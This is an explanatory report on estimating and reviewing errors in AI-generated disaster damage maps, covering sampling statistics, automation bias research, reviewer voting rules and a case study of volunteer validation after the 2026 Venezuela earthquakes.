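A random sample shows how much damage a map has missed without anyone having to check every building. Imagine a town with 70,000 buildings. The model has flagged 8,000 and left 60,000 unflagged, and cloud hid the other 2,000. Reviewers draw 600 of the unflagged buildings at random and find that 12 are damaged:

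share missed = 12 ÷ 600 = 2%

estimated number missed = 2% × 60,000 = 1,200

Another sample of 600 would probably give a slightly different answer, so the estimate needs a range. The usual formula for a 95 percent interval is:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ sample size)

= 0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 600)

= 0.02 ± 0.011

This gives roughly 530 to 1,870 missed buildings. The formula is only approximate when the sample contains so few damaged buildings. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from about 690 to 2,080, so a cautious planner should allow for about 2,000. HASTE's reports also apply a finite-population correction, which narrows the interval when the sample is a large part of the total. The correction makes almost no difference for a sample of 600 buildings out of 60,000, but would narrow the interval by more than a third for 600 out of 1,000.

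The result can also be used to estimate recall. If reviewers confirm 6,400 of the 8,000 flags, the map correctly flags 6,400 of about 7,600 damaged buildings, or 84 percent. With the first interval, recall could be from 77 to 92 percent. None of this applies to the 2,000 clouded buildings, which should stay on the map as unknown until there is a better image.

The sample has to come from the whole list of unflagged buildings. Damage tends to cluster, so reviewers who check 600 buildings in six convenient blocks could easily miss a badly damaged district. The estimate also covers only the kinds of building in the sample. In Jamaica, Microsoft's lab extrapolated only to buildings larger than 50 square metres, so its estimate for Black River leaves out the smallest homes.

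Reviewers' mistakes matter more here because damage is so rare in the sample. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of the intact buildings as damaged, they add about six false cases to the sample and about 600 to the estimate for the town. It's worth having someone take a second, slower look at every building in the sample that a reviewer calls damaged. The estimate also leaves out any damage that the overhead image doesn't show.

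### When the sample finds no damage

A map may have missed some damaged buildings even if reviewers find none in a sample of 600. The **rule of three** gives an upper limit on the damaged share. If a random sample of *n* buildings contains no damaged ones, the share is below 3 ÷ *n* with about 95 percent confidence, which is 0.5 percent for a sample of 600.

The rule estimates how common damage could be while still leaving a 5 percent chance that a sample contains no damaged buildings. If a share *p* of the buildings is damaged, the chance that all *n* buildings in the sample are intact is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

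For 600 buildings, the limit is 0.5 percent, so the map could still have missed damage to up to 300 of the town's 60,000 unflagged buildings. To lower that number to 100, reviewers would need to check 1,800 buildings and find no missed damage.

### Using the model to choose the sample

Purely random sampling is inefficient when most of the damage is in a few places. Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023), in *DISCount*, use a model's own results to decide where people look, and then correct for having looked there more often. The method estimates the total number of damaged buildings:

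1. The model counts the damaged buildings in every tile of the image.
2. The software draws tiles at random, but a tile with twice the model count is twice as likely to come up.
3. People count the damaged buildings in the chosen tiles.
4. The software divides each human count by the model's count for that tile and averages the results.
5. It multiplies the model's total by that average.

Suppose the model counts 8,000 damaged buildings across the town. In four chosen tiles, people count 0.7, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 times as many as the model did. The average is 0.95, so the corrected total is 7,600. With only four tiles, the method's 95 percent interval is about 6,300 to 8,900, and Perez and colleagues warn that such intervals can be too narrow when the sample is small. Reviewers can keep adding tiles until the interval is narrow enough for the decision at hand.

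The researchers tested the method on bird counts from weather radar and on satellite images of 31,394 buildings after the 2018 tsunami in Palu, Indonesia. It needed 9 to 12 times less labelling than drawing tiles purely at random. The saving might be smaller after a new disaster, because the damage model had trained on the xBD dataset, which includes Palu.

The correction only works if every tile with damage has some chance of selection. People never check a tile where the model's count is zero, so they miss any damage in it. Perez and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to each count, but this can make the estimate unstable. If a tile has an adjusted count of 0.1 and people find five damaged buildings in it, the ratio of their count to the adjusted count is 50, and that tile will dominate the average. A team may be better off taking a separate, ordinary random sample of the zero-count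 tiles.

The same sample of tiles can give separate estimates for several districts. But if the sample includes no tiles from a district, the formula returns an estimate of zero damaged buildings there. The team has to replace that zero with "no estimate" so that nobody takes it to mean the district has no damage.

### Estimating the workload

Before inviting reviewers, a team can estimate how many hours it needs:

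hours = buildings × reviewers per building × seconds per look ÷ 3,600

If five reviewers each spend five seconds on every building, checking 8,000 flagged buildings takes about 56 hours of work. Ten volunteers could finish in a little under six hours each. Checking the random sample of 600 the same way adds only about four hours in total.

Five seconds is optimistic, though. Perez and colleagues mention an earlier project in which people screened nearly 64,000 possible bird roosts in 184 hours, or about ten seconds each. With five reviewers per building, checking the flagged buildings would take 111 hours at that pace, or 400 hours at the 36 seconds per building in Dewberry's account. With one analyst per building, it would take 80 hours at Dewberry's pace. Dewberry's analysts were probably making a fuller assessment than a yes or no. A team can measure its own speed by timing a few people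 on 50 buildings.

The formula leaves out training, slow connections, breaks and settling disagreements, but it helps to compare options. Having five reviewers check each of the 60,000 unflagged buildings would take about 417 hours of reviewers' time, even at five seconds per check, and would find around 1,200 damaged ones. Few teams have that much time in the first days, so the sample is useful.

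It makes sense to check the critical sites and the random sample first. If the sample shows that the map has missed a lot of damage in one district, the team can send its reviewers there before they spend 56 hours on the flags.

### Whether agreement between models can replace review

Running a second model costs much less than recruiting reviewers, and people could then check only the results on which the two models disagree. How safe this is depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose a town has 1,000 damaged buildings and each model misses 40 percent of them. If their errors are unrelated, both models will miss about 160 buildings (0.4 × 0.4 × 1,000), but if their errors are identical, both will miss the same 400 and comparing them won't reveal any of those buildings.

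Models from different organisations can make the same mistakes, as happened with Microsoft's and Google's maps of the Turkish health facilities. Of the seven facilities known to be damaged, two were on both damage lists, two were on only one, and three were on neither. A reviewer who checked only the disagreements would have come across the two on one list but missed the three on neither. Ramachandran and colleagues had too few damaged facilities to show whether shared errors are common.

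Models can share errors because they learned from the same data. Robinson and colleagues credit xBD, and the competition built on it, with driving much of the progress in damage models. If xBD's annotators consistently misjudged some kind of roof, two models trained on their labels could both repeat the mistake. Models trained on different data can still make the same error when they use the same image. If a roof looks whole from above, neither model can detect the collapsed floor beneath it. If both models take building footprints from the same base map, a building missing from that map will be missing from both results.

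Disagreement between results is more useful than agreement because reviewers can use it to decide where to look. After the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, Microsoft's lab had five satellite scenes, some overlapping, and recorded disagreements between them as an uncertainty value on each building for later review. Agreement is more reliable when the models use different kinds of evidence, such as radar and optical images, but the random sample should still include some buildings that neither model flagged.

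### Publishing before review

Search teams often leave before anyone could finish 56 hours of checking. Publishing an unreviewed map is reasonable if it's labeled as unreviewed, responders only need to know which districts are worst hit, and they can change course when better information arrives. Results for whole blocks are safer to release early than results for single buildings, because some of the errors cancel out.

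Copernicus has released coarse results of this kind, although analysts made them. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* describes Copernicus's preliminary maps of the 2023 Turkish earthquakes. Most showed damage by city block. Some places, including Kahramanmaraş, also had maps with a point for each damaged or suspected damaged building.

Even an urgent map should be checked for a few minutes before release. One person can look at 100 random flags in under ten minutes, and can also check that the building footprints line up with the image and that buildings hidden by cloud are marked as unknown. The team should hold the map back if most of those flags are wrong, or if the image is as unsuitable as the one from Dekle Beach, where changing the image size changed most of the labels.

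It should also hold back building-level results if someone might use them for a decision that is hard to undo, such as demolishing a house or refusing aid. People often use maps for more than their original purpose. FEMA officials told GovCIO Media & Research that their rapid assessments guide the first response, give later inspections a starting point and may affect grant decisions.

After Hurricane Ian, FEMA used mapping data to carry out 5,627 inspections without an in-person visit, which led to $78.3 million in aid, or about $13,900 per inspection. Paying people sooner because their damage is clearly visible seems defensible, since the main risk is some misspent money. Refusing someone aid because a map shows no damage is much harder to justify, because these maps can miss many damaged buildings.

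### Dropping the automated results

Reviewers sometimes do better to ignore the model's flags. A simple way to test the flags is to draw 200 flagged and 200 unflagged buildings at random and compare how many in each group are damaged. If 60 percent of the flagged buildings and 2 percent of the unflagged ones are damaged, the flags are worth following. If the figures are 12 and 10 percent, checking flagged buildings is little better than choosing buildings at random.

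The team can then use other information to decide where to look. *IS-COUNT* (2021) used outside data to choose which places to examine instead of sampling them uniformly, which made its counts of buildings and cars much more accurate. After an earthquake, the team could combine a map of how hard the ground shook with a map of where people live.

In a small town, a team may not need a model. Three analysts who each check 100 buildings an hour can look at all 2,000 buildings in under seven hours, including the ones a model would not have flagged.

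## Organising reviewers so that they catch errors

After choosing which buildings to check, a team has to decide whether reviewers see the model's answer, how many people look at each building, and who settles disagreements. These choices affect how many errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer can look at a wrong label and leave it unchanged.

### What a single reviewer leaves unchanged

In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) followed 74,128 views of buildings through three rounds of labelling. The images came from drones, crewed aircraft and satellites after nine disasters, mostly hurricanes. Of the 187 people who made the first labels, 179 were school students. They received about seven minutes of instruction, practised for about 45 minutes while organisers corrected misunderstandings, and then worked unsupervised. One reviewer then checked each piece of an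 image and approved the labels, edited them or sent them back for someone else to redo. Finally, a committee examined the buildings and made the final decision on every label.

| Image source | Initial labels that differed from the committee's | Labels that still differed after individual review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | unknown | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 25.27% | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 36.95% | 20.86% |

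The drone figure is missing because the researchers did not keep the first drone labels. For the other two sources, individual review closed a little under half of the gap between the students and the committee.

The most useful finding is where the rest of the gap came from. When a reviewer changed a satellite label, the committee agreed with the new label 77.2 percent of the time. When a reviewer left one alone, the committee changed it 20.3 percent of the time. Together with the rates above, these figures imply that reviewers changed roughly 240 of every 1,000 satellite labels:

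| What the reviewer did | Labels | Committee agreed | Committee changed the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the label | 240 | 185 | 55 |
| Left it unchanged | 760 | 606 | 154 |

About three quarters of the committee's changes were therefore to labels the reviewer had not edited. A supervisor who rechecks only the reviewer's edits would miss those labels. The committee changed about 23 percent of the edits, so they were hardly more error-prone than the other labels.

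The committee's labels are not ground truth, because nobody compared them with on-site inspections. The committee also had more information than the individual reviewers. For satellite and crewed images, it saw views from both sources side by side, and it saw whole buildings, while the earlier rounds used image tiles that often cut a building in two. Some of its changes may have come from that information rather than discussion. The three image sources also covered different disasters and had different annotators, so image detail may not explain all of the difference between them.

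The labels under review also came from people, and reviewers may treat a model's labels differently. Experiments on automation bias give some idea of how.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A damage reviewer with this bias might accept a false alarm, or overlook a collapsed house because the model didn't flag it.

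*Evaluating the Impact of Human Explanation Strategies on Human-AI Visual Decision-Making* (Morrison, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond to wrong suggestions about satellite images of disasters. Sixty online participants judged the damage in pairs of images from before and after a disaster. They then saw an assessment supposedly from an AI, followed by marks on the image and written reasons, and could change their answer at each stage. Participants in an earlier study had actually produced all of this material. When the assessment was wrong, some people who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one.

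Explanations that gave a cause for the damage misled people less than other explanations. But when the assessment was wrong, the researchers used a different image with each kind of explanation. They paired the causal explanation with a wildfire image, and earlier participants had found wildfire images easiest to judge. Only 15 people saw each combination, so the result is a weak basis for designing explanations.

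Specialists also switch from right answers to wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts judged whether a tissue sample's share of tumour cells was above or below 25 percent, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed their answer in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. Those 38 harmful switches were about 7 percent of all assessments. The rate would be higher if only cases with wrong advice were counted, since the 560 apparently include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

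The evidence for automation bias is weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Those four all had specialists doing realistic tasks, while five of the nine that found it used online workers with no stake in the result. Trained analysts may therefore be less prone to the bias than volunteers, but expertise doesn't rule it out. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), five experts accepted a drone system's false report that a person was in the scene.

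A much larger experiment used tables instead of images. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online participants ten tables of company emissions, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. Some participants had to supply the right number whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, compared with 66).

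Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. Participants' grasp of the rules seems to have mattered a great deal, since they caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 percent of errors that required applying the task's definitions. A damage reviewer could notice that an empty car park was wrongly flagged and still accept the wrong damage grade for a house.

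### When people and models do better together

Adding people can make a good model's results worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone (Hedges' g), but 0.23 lower than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone.

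The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people lowered the score to 0.54 below the AI's alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In a comparable experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI.

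A team making a damage map should therefore find out how well its reviewers do without the model, especially before letting them overrule a radar map.

The experiments are a few years old, and in more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so other arrangements may work better. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the meta-analysis, argues that people need to be able to learn how to work with an AI, and that researchers should build this into their experiments. It also points out that gains are well documented when people and AI judge independently and a statistical method combines their answers. A damage team can apply both ideas by telling reviewers soon after each batch which answers were wrong, and by collecting the reviewers' judgements before showing them the model's.

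### What voting can fix

Independent judgements also make voting possible. Suppose five reviewers each have a 70 percent chance of being right about a building, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if three, four or all five of them are right:

three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309

four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360

five right: 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168

The total is about 84 percent. The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three reviewers are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right.

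Now suppose the image is misleading, for example because an intact roof hides a collapsed floor, and each reviewer has only a 30 percent chance of being right. By the same calculation, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, so voting is less accurate than relying on a single reviewer.

| Number of reviewers | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 30% of the time |
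|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

Most disasters produce both kinds of image. If a fifth of the buildings have misleading images, five reviewers reach a correct majority for about 70 percent of all buildings, compared with 62 percent for one reviewer. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the figure above 80 percent. For example, in the 2025 comparison by Manzini and colleagues, some damage showed up only in drone images, and five people looking at the same satellite image would probably all miss much of it.

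A lopsided vote doesn't prove that the answer is right. At least four of the five reviewers agree on the wrong answer about 53 percent of the time with the misleading image, which is as often as at least four agree on the right answer with the clear image.

Showing every reviewer the model's answer can cause the same problem, because a wrong suggestion may lead several of them to make the same mistake. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same suggestions may overstate the quality of their work.

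### The number of votes needed to mark damage

A majority rule is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 buildings are damaged. Each reviewer notices 60 percent of the damaged buildings and wrongly marks 5 percent of the intact ones, again with unrelated mistakes. The number of votes needed to mark a building as damaged changes the result considerably:

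| Rule | Damaged buildings found, of 50 | Intact buildings marked, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30 | 48 |
| At least two of three agree | 32 | 7 |
| Any one of three reports damage | 47 | 135 |

In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) found a similar pattern in an experiment on aerial images. They asked 24 students to find small solar panels in photographs of the Negev desert. Half worked in teams of three whose members searched separately and then voted. The rest worked in teams where one person marked the panels and two others reviewed the marks in turn. In every arrangement, participants missed panels more often than they marked ones that weren't there. Teamwork raised precision by about 3.5 percentage points over individual work, but did not significantly change recall.

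Independent voting also had about 3 points higher precision than successive review, with no significant difference in recall. The comparison included only four teams of each kind, so it is modest support for separate votes over a chain of reviewers. Manzini and colleagues recommend committees, but their study can't show that the committee was more accurate, because they used the committee's own labels as the standard.

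It therefore makes sense to collect separate votes first and keep the committee for difficult cases. Under the "any one of three" rule, the committee would review about 182 buildings instead of 1,000, including 47 of the 50 damaged ones. Volunteer platforms such as MapSwipe, an app for checking satellite images, need a voting rule that suits their purpose, because a rule designed to confirm damage may work poorly for finding it.

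### Hiding the model's answer

Reviewers should judge a building before they see the model's answer. The team then has a record of independent answers to count as votes, and can see how often the model changes people's minds for the worse. This does not prevent automation bias, since people in both the satellite and the pathology experiments gave their own answer first and some still switched. A team can also hide the model's answer from reviewers entirely, and have software compare it with theirs and send disagreements to someone else.

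Hiding the flags achieves little if reviewers know that every building in their queue has one. The team can mix in unflagged buildings, including the random sample it needs to estimate missed damage. If 600 sampled buildings are spread among 8,000 flagged ones, they make up only 7 percent of the queue, and reviewers may soon guess that nearly everything is flagged. The team could avoid this by starting with batches that are half flagged and half unflagged, though the right mix is a matter of judgement.

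Reviewers can also give their first answer before seeing explanations or confidence scores. In the meta-analysis, neither significantly affected how well people and AI performed together on average, and the drone study found that explanations made automation bias worse.

### Choosing the answer buttons

Rejecting a label should take no more effort than accepting it. Beck and colleagues' result supports this, and participants in the fAIr test complained that outlines were hard to fix. If a rejected label needs a new outline or damage grade, someone else can supply it later. Easier rejection will probably also lead reviewers to reject more correct flags, so a second person should confirm each rejection before the building comes off the damage list.

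For a first round, four answers are usually enough:

- visible damage
- no visible damage
- can't tell
- a problem with the image or outline

This list rests on judgement, but it makes sense to keep it short because people and models both struggle with the middle damage grades. Without a "can't tell" option, a reviewer choosing between "damaged" and "undamaged" has to guess when cloud hides a roof. The team should not count "can't tell" as a vote for an intact building.

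Manzini and colleagues also recommend adapting the labels to the image source. In crewed aircraft images, their annotators reported less damage than the committee did, and in satellite images they reported more. The researchers did not test other sets of labels, so their advice is a reasonable inference from these errors.

### Training reviewers and testing them

Training should concentrate on definitions and difficult examples, because people did worst on those in the emissions experiment. The examples should come from the same kind of image that reviewers will see and include intact buildings that look damaged. Manzini and colleagues cite a study of 50 people in which training improved the accuracy of land cover labels on satellite images. Their own project doesn't show how much training is enough, since everyone received the same short session.

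Long experience may matter less for simple searches. Six of the students looking for solar panels had worked on annotation projects for an average of 22 months, but they did no better than the others. Giving their votes double weight did not help find panels either. Six people and one kind of object provide only weak evidence, but the result suggests using volunteers for the first round and saving analysts for cases that need interpretation.

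Seeded test items are buildings that the team has already labelled correctly and hides among the ordinary ones. If reviewers see the model's labels, the test items should include both undamaged buildings that the model flagged and damaged buildings that it missed. The correct labels need to come from better evidence than the image on the reviewer's screen, such as a drone photograph or a field check.

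Ten items with wrong labels in a batch of 200 can reveal a serious problem with a reviewer's work. A reviewer who normally catches 80 percent of wrong labels has about a 3 percent chance of missing five or more of the ten. Among 40 such reviewers, one would probably miss that many by chance, so it's worth giving a reviewer who does so another batch before drawing conclusions. With only three wrong labels, the same reviewer would miss at least two about 10 percent of the time, too often for that result to be a useful warning.

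Nobody has established the right shift length for damage review, but a break about every 45 minutes is a reasonable start. Comparing test results from the beginning and end of a shift will show whether the shift is short enough. The pathology experiment gives some reason to avoid tight deadlines for individual buildings. It is doubtful that bonuses reduce careless work, although the bonus in the emissions experiment was only £0.75.

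### When to escalate

A building should go to an analyst or committee if reviewers disagree about it, if one of them reports damage that the others don't, or if a mistake about it would be especially serious. The committee should also check a random sample of the labels that reviewers accepted without dispute. Manzini and colleagues' findings support this second check most directly, because most of the remaining disagreement was in labels that nobody had changed.

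If several people answer "can't tell", more votes on the same image will not help. The team needs another image or a field check. The committee should also get the best available images, as it did in the 2026 study.

After individual review, the odds that the committee would change a satellite label were 3.6 times those for a drone label. A team with both kinds of image should therefore probably spend more of its review time on satellite labels, unless reviewers can settle them faster by checking a drone image of the same building.

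### Signs that review has become a formality

Reviewers can process thousands of buildings without correcting many errors. If a sample has shown that 80 percent of a model's flags are right, a careful reviewer should reject about one in five. The chance that 20 randomly chosen flags are all correct is about 1 percent (0.8²⁰). Beck and colleagues suggest watching for people who accept or reject every suggestion.

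Viewing time is harder to interpret. The annotators in the 2026 study typically spent between 1.3 and 2 seconds on each building or part of one, and the committee later changed many of their labels. But in the emissions experiment, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, although people who took longer did catch more errors once the researchers allowed for other differences between participants. A short viewing time is therefore a reason to check someone's answers, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

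| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer accepts nearly every label | The model is right about nearly every building in the batch | Ask someone who can't see the labels to judge the same buildings |
| Viewing times are very short | The damage is obvious, as in a burnt-out street | Compare the reviewer's test results with those of slower colleagues |
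| A reviewer misses many test items | There were few items, or the official answers are wrong | Recheck the answers and add more items |
| Nobody answers "can't tell" in a partly clouded area | The batch lies outside the cloud | Open the images for a few of the answers |
| Rejections become rarer during a shift | The later buildings are easier | Give part of the last batch to a rested reviewer |

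If the problem is real, the team should mark the affected buildings as unreviewed and give them to another reviewer without showing the earlier answers. Replacing people is unlikely to solve a problem that many reviewers have, so the team should look for a common cause, such as an unclear definition, a slow "reject" button or an image that doesn't show the damage.

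## A crowd check in practice: the 2026 Venezuela earthquakes

On the evening of 24 June 2026, two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela less than a minute apart. International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) gives their magnitudes as 7.2 and 7.5. By late September the official death toll had reached 6,509, according to DisasterAWARE's *Venezuela's June 2026 Earthquake Doublet* (2026). The worst damage was in Caracas, the capital, and in La Guaira, the coastal state just north of it.

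The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) combined AI damage maps from different organisations and asked volunteers to check the flagged places. HOT published its counts and voting rule, so readers can work out which errors the volunteers could correct and which they had no chance to see.

### The first week

HOT began coordinated mapping on 25 June, according to a post in *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response* (2026), a thread on the OpenStreetMap forum. OpenStreetMap then showed very few of the buildings in the affected towns. AWS reports that 451 volunteers added about 53,000 of them in less than a week.

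Damage mapping began before the base map was finished. HOT's tool fAIr drew its own building outlines on images from before the earthquakes, and a second model estimated the damage to each building. AWS writes that responders had fAIr's results, including damage predictions, within 24 hours. The predictions in the published dataset must have been made later, because the earliest post-earthquake image listed in Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* dates from 26 June. Estimates of building density need only older images, so HOT could have delivered those sooner. It released the damage dataset on 28 June and a recalculated version on 2 July.

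UN-SPIDER's *Supporting the International Response* reports that persistent cloud limited the optical images and that pre-earthquake images were scarce for parts of the area.

### Three estimates of the damage

HOT used up to three sources for each area. The main one, fAIr, covered every area. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab supplied a map for part of the coast, and researchers at Oregon State University and the City University of New York supplied an experimental product based on Sentinel-1 radar.

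fAIr's damage model compares an image from before the disaster with one from after it. It starts with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model that its developers left unchanged. They trained only the later parts, which turn DINOv3's description of the image into a damage map with four grades, from undamaged to destroyed. The last part is "ordinal", meaning that it treats the grades as steps on a scale and not as unrelated labels.

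The model was trained on xBD, a collection of data from past disasters, so its training data apparently included no Venezuelan examples. Microsoft's lab usually trains a new model on each scene, so agreement between its model and this one is more informative than agreement between two models trained on xBD. Both would still miss damage hidden from above. xBD's licence forbids commercial use, and the restriction carries over to fAIr's damage layers, which could matter to a company hired to clear debris.

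These are fAIr's counts in the version of 2 July. The totals and percentages come from adding up HOT's figures.

| Area | Buildings | Destroyed | Major damage | Minor damage | Share flagged | Volunteer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 246 | 1,507 | 12,074 | 9% | In progress |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 140 | 424 | 2,680 | 18% | Finished |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 285 | 566 | 2,212 | 13% | In progress |
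| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 59 | 64 | 311 | 8% | In progress |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 16 | 90 | 413 | 21% | None |
| Morón | 12,369 | 75 | 188 | 719 | 8% | Not listed |
| Total | 220,350 | 821 | 2,839 | 18,409 | 10% | |

Of the 22,069 buildings flagged as damaged, 3,660 have major damage or worse. The rest, more than four fifths, have only minor damage, the grade on which satellite and drone labels often disagreed after the American hurricanes. Any single total therefore depends on whether minor damage is counted. Caracas accounts for 63 percent of the 22,069 buildings, and HOT trusted its Caracas layer least.

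Other organisations published very different numbers. NASA's satellite imagery showed significant damage to at least 58,000 buildings, according to Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026). ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026), an analysis for relief organisations, explains that such figures differ because the sources used different methods, covered different areas and measured damage differently. ACAPS recommends treating the figures as a range.

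The range is not like a confidence interval, though, since the highest figure may just cover the largest area. The sources are more useful for ranking places. All the sources ACAPS compared ranked La Guaira first, but they disagreed on whether Carabobo state or the capital came second. A relief organisation could therefore use them to decide with some confidence where to send its first teams, but not to estimate how many families would need tents.

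### Why HOT offered the Caracas map only as a screening aid

HOT explains that most of the damage in Caracas was inside buildings or in "soft" storeys, where it can't be seen from directly above. A soft storey is much weaker than the floors above it, often because it is an open ground floor with shops or parking instead of solid walls. In an earthquake, its columns can lean or fail while the flats above stay intact.

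HOT therefore described the Caracas layer as a screening aid for human review. The layer had little support from the other sources. Microsoft's map did not cover the city, and the radar product detected no damage there, even though Caracas was one of the two worst-hit places in the country. The radar result therefore reflects the limits of the method more than the condition of the city. UN-SPIDER relays a similar warning about Valencia, further west, where areas marked "low damage" on a radar map may be severely damaged.

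A second optical map shows how uncertain the Caracas figures are. Wuhan University counted 2,194 damaged and 6,311 undamaged buildings in the Capital District, which includes much of Caracas. That is 26 percent damaged, compared with 9 percent on fAIr's map. The university also counted more damaged buildings in the district than fAIr graded as major or worse in the whole city. It may have concentrated on badly hit streets or counted lighter damage, so the comparison doesn't show which map is more accurate.

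If a screening aid flags a building for this kind of damage, that may be a good reason to send an engineer, but the lack of a flag doesn't make a block of flats safe to skip. Volunteers looking at the same image can't find the damage the aid misses, so HOT's decision to run a volunteer check in Caracas as well is hard to justify, except as a way to remove obvious false alarms.

### How the volunteers voted

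Before the volunteers started, HOT laid a standard hexagonal grid called H3 over the flagged buildings. At the size HOT used, each hexagon covers about 2,150 square metres, is roughly 50 metres across and can hold several houses. HOT considers the neighbourhood results from this grid more robust than its results for single buildings, which it calls advisory.

HOT used the grid to compare all three sources, and treated agreement between them as a sign of higher confidence. For the volunteers, it merged only fAIr's and Microsoft's flags on the grid, because people can't confirm a radar change by looking at an ordinary image. It recorded which of the two had flagged each hexagon.

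The volunteers worked in MapSwipe, an app for checking satellite images. Researchers had studied its use for damage assessment after the 2021 Haiti earthquake, and Groß, Herfort and colleagues (2023) noted in *Exploring MapSwipe as a Crowdsourcing Tool for (Rapid) Damage Assessment* that crowdsourced damage assessment was not yet an established part of disaster response. The Venezuela project attracted 600 volunteers in four days, according to the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's slides, *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*. Volunteers had to decide whether each area had suffered any damage, and could answer yes or say they were uncertain.

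Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas* explains how those answers became a verdict, using the labels "damaged" and "not sure":

damaged share = "damaged" votes ÷ all votes

If the share is above 50 percent, the verdict is "accepted", which means confirmed damage. At 50 percent or below, the verdict is "uncertain".

| "Damaged" votes | Damaged share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 100% | Accepted |
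| 4 of 7 | 57% | Accepted |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | Uncertain |
| 0 of 7 | 0% | Uncertain |

The middle two rows represent almost the same evidence. If one of the four people who saw damage in the second row had answered "not sure", that hexagon would also have been uncertain. The last row is a bigger problem because the verdict would be the same as for an evenly split vote whether all seven people saw sound roofs or cloud covered the whole hexagon.

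### What the verdicts can and can't show

No combination of votes can classify a hexagon as undamaged. HOT counts a reviewer who did not mark damage as "not sure", so the file does not distinguish people who saw an intact roof from people who couldn't see the roof. A planner can treat an accepted hexagon as a place where most volunteers saw damage. An uncertain hexagon is much less informative, and it would be a mistake to cross it off a list of places to visit.

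This also makes it hard to judge how often the models were right. Suppose volunteers check 1,000 flagged hexagons, accept 600 and leave 400 uncertain. Even if no volunteer mistook an intact building for a damaged one, the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 60 percent, if the 400 are all intact, to 100 percent, if they all contain damage that the volunteers couldn't make out. HOT doesn't state in its description of the data what share of hexagons the volunteers confirmed, but anyone can calculate it from the verdicts in the file. That figure is better described as the share confirmed than as the models' precision.

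The volunteers also judged whole areas rather than individual buildings. If fAIr flags four of the ten houses in a hexagon and only one has lost part of its roof, volunteers who see that damage will correctly confirm the hexagon, but the three false alarms will stay on the building map. The damaged share also doesn't measure how severe the damage is. A value of 0.57 means that four of seven volunteers saw some damage, and the hexagon could contain one broken roof or ten collapsed houses.

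HOT showed the volunteers only hexagons that fAIr or Microsoft had flagged, so the results provide no estimate of recall.

Public descriptions of the project claim a more thorough check than this. AWS writes that HOT used volunteers to validate every prediction and names Caraballeda, La Guaira and Caracas as the first three cities finished. Smart City Dialog's *Tectonic shift in urban disaster response* (2026), a summary for city officials, says that volunteers "on the ground" validated each prediction. But HOT's dataset listed no volunteer project for Naiguatá on 2 July, volunteers never checked the radar predictions, and one vote on a hexagon could cover several building predictions. HOT may have checked more areas later, since its results file has codes for eight places, including Naiguatá and Morón. A mayor who read the summary could easily believe that people had inspected the buildings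 in person, but MapSwipe volunteers look at images on a screen, wherever they live.

The International Charter, through which space agencies supply images after disasters, lists one of its Venezuela products as "AI generated, Human validated building damages". A title such as "areas where most volunteers saw damage" would describe more precisely what the votes established.

### Places outside the damage maps

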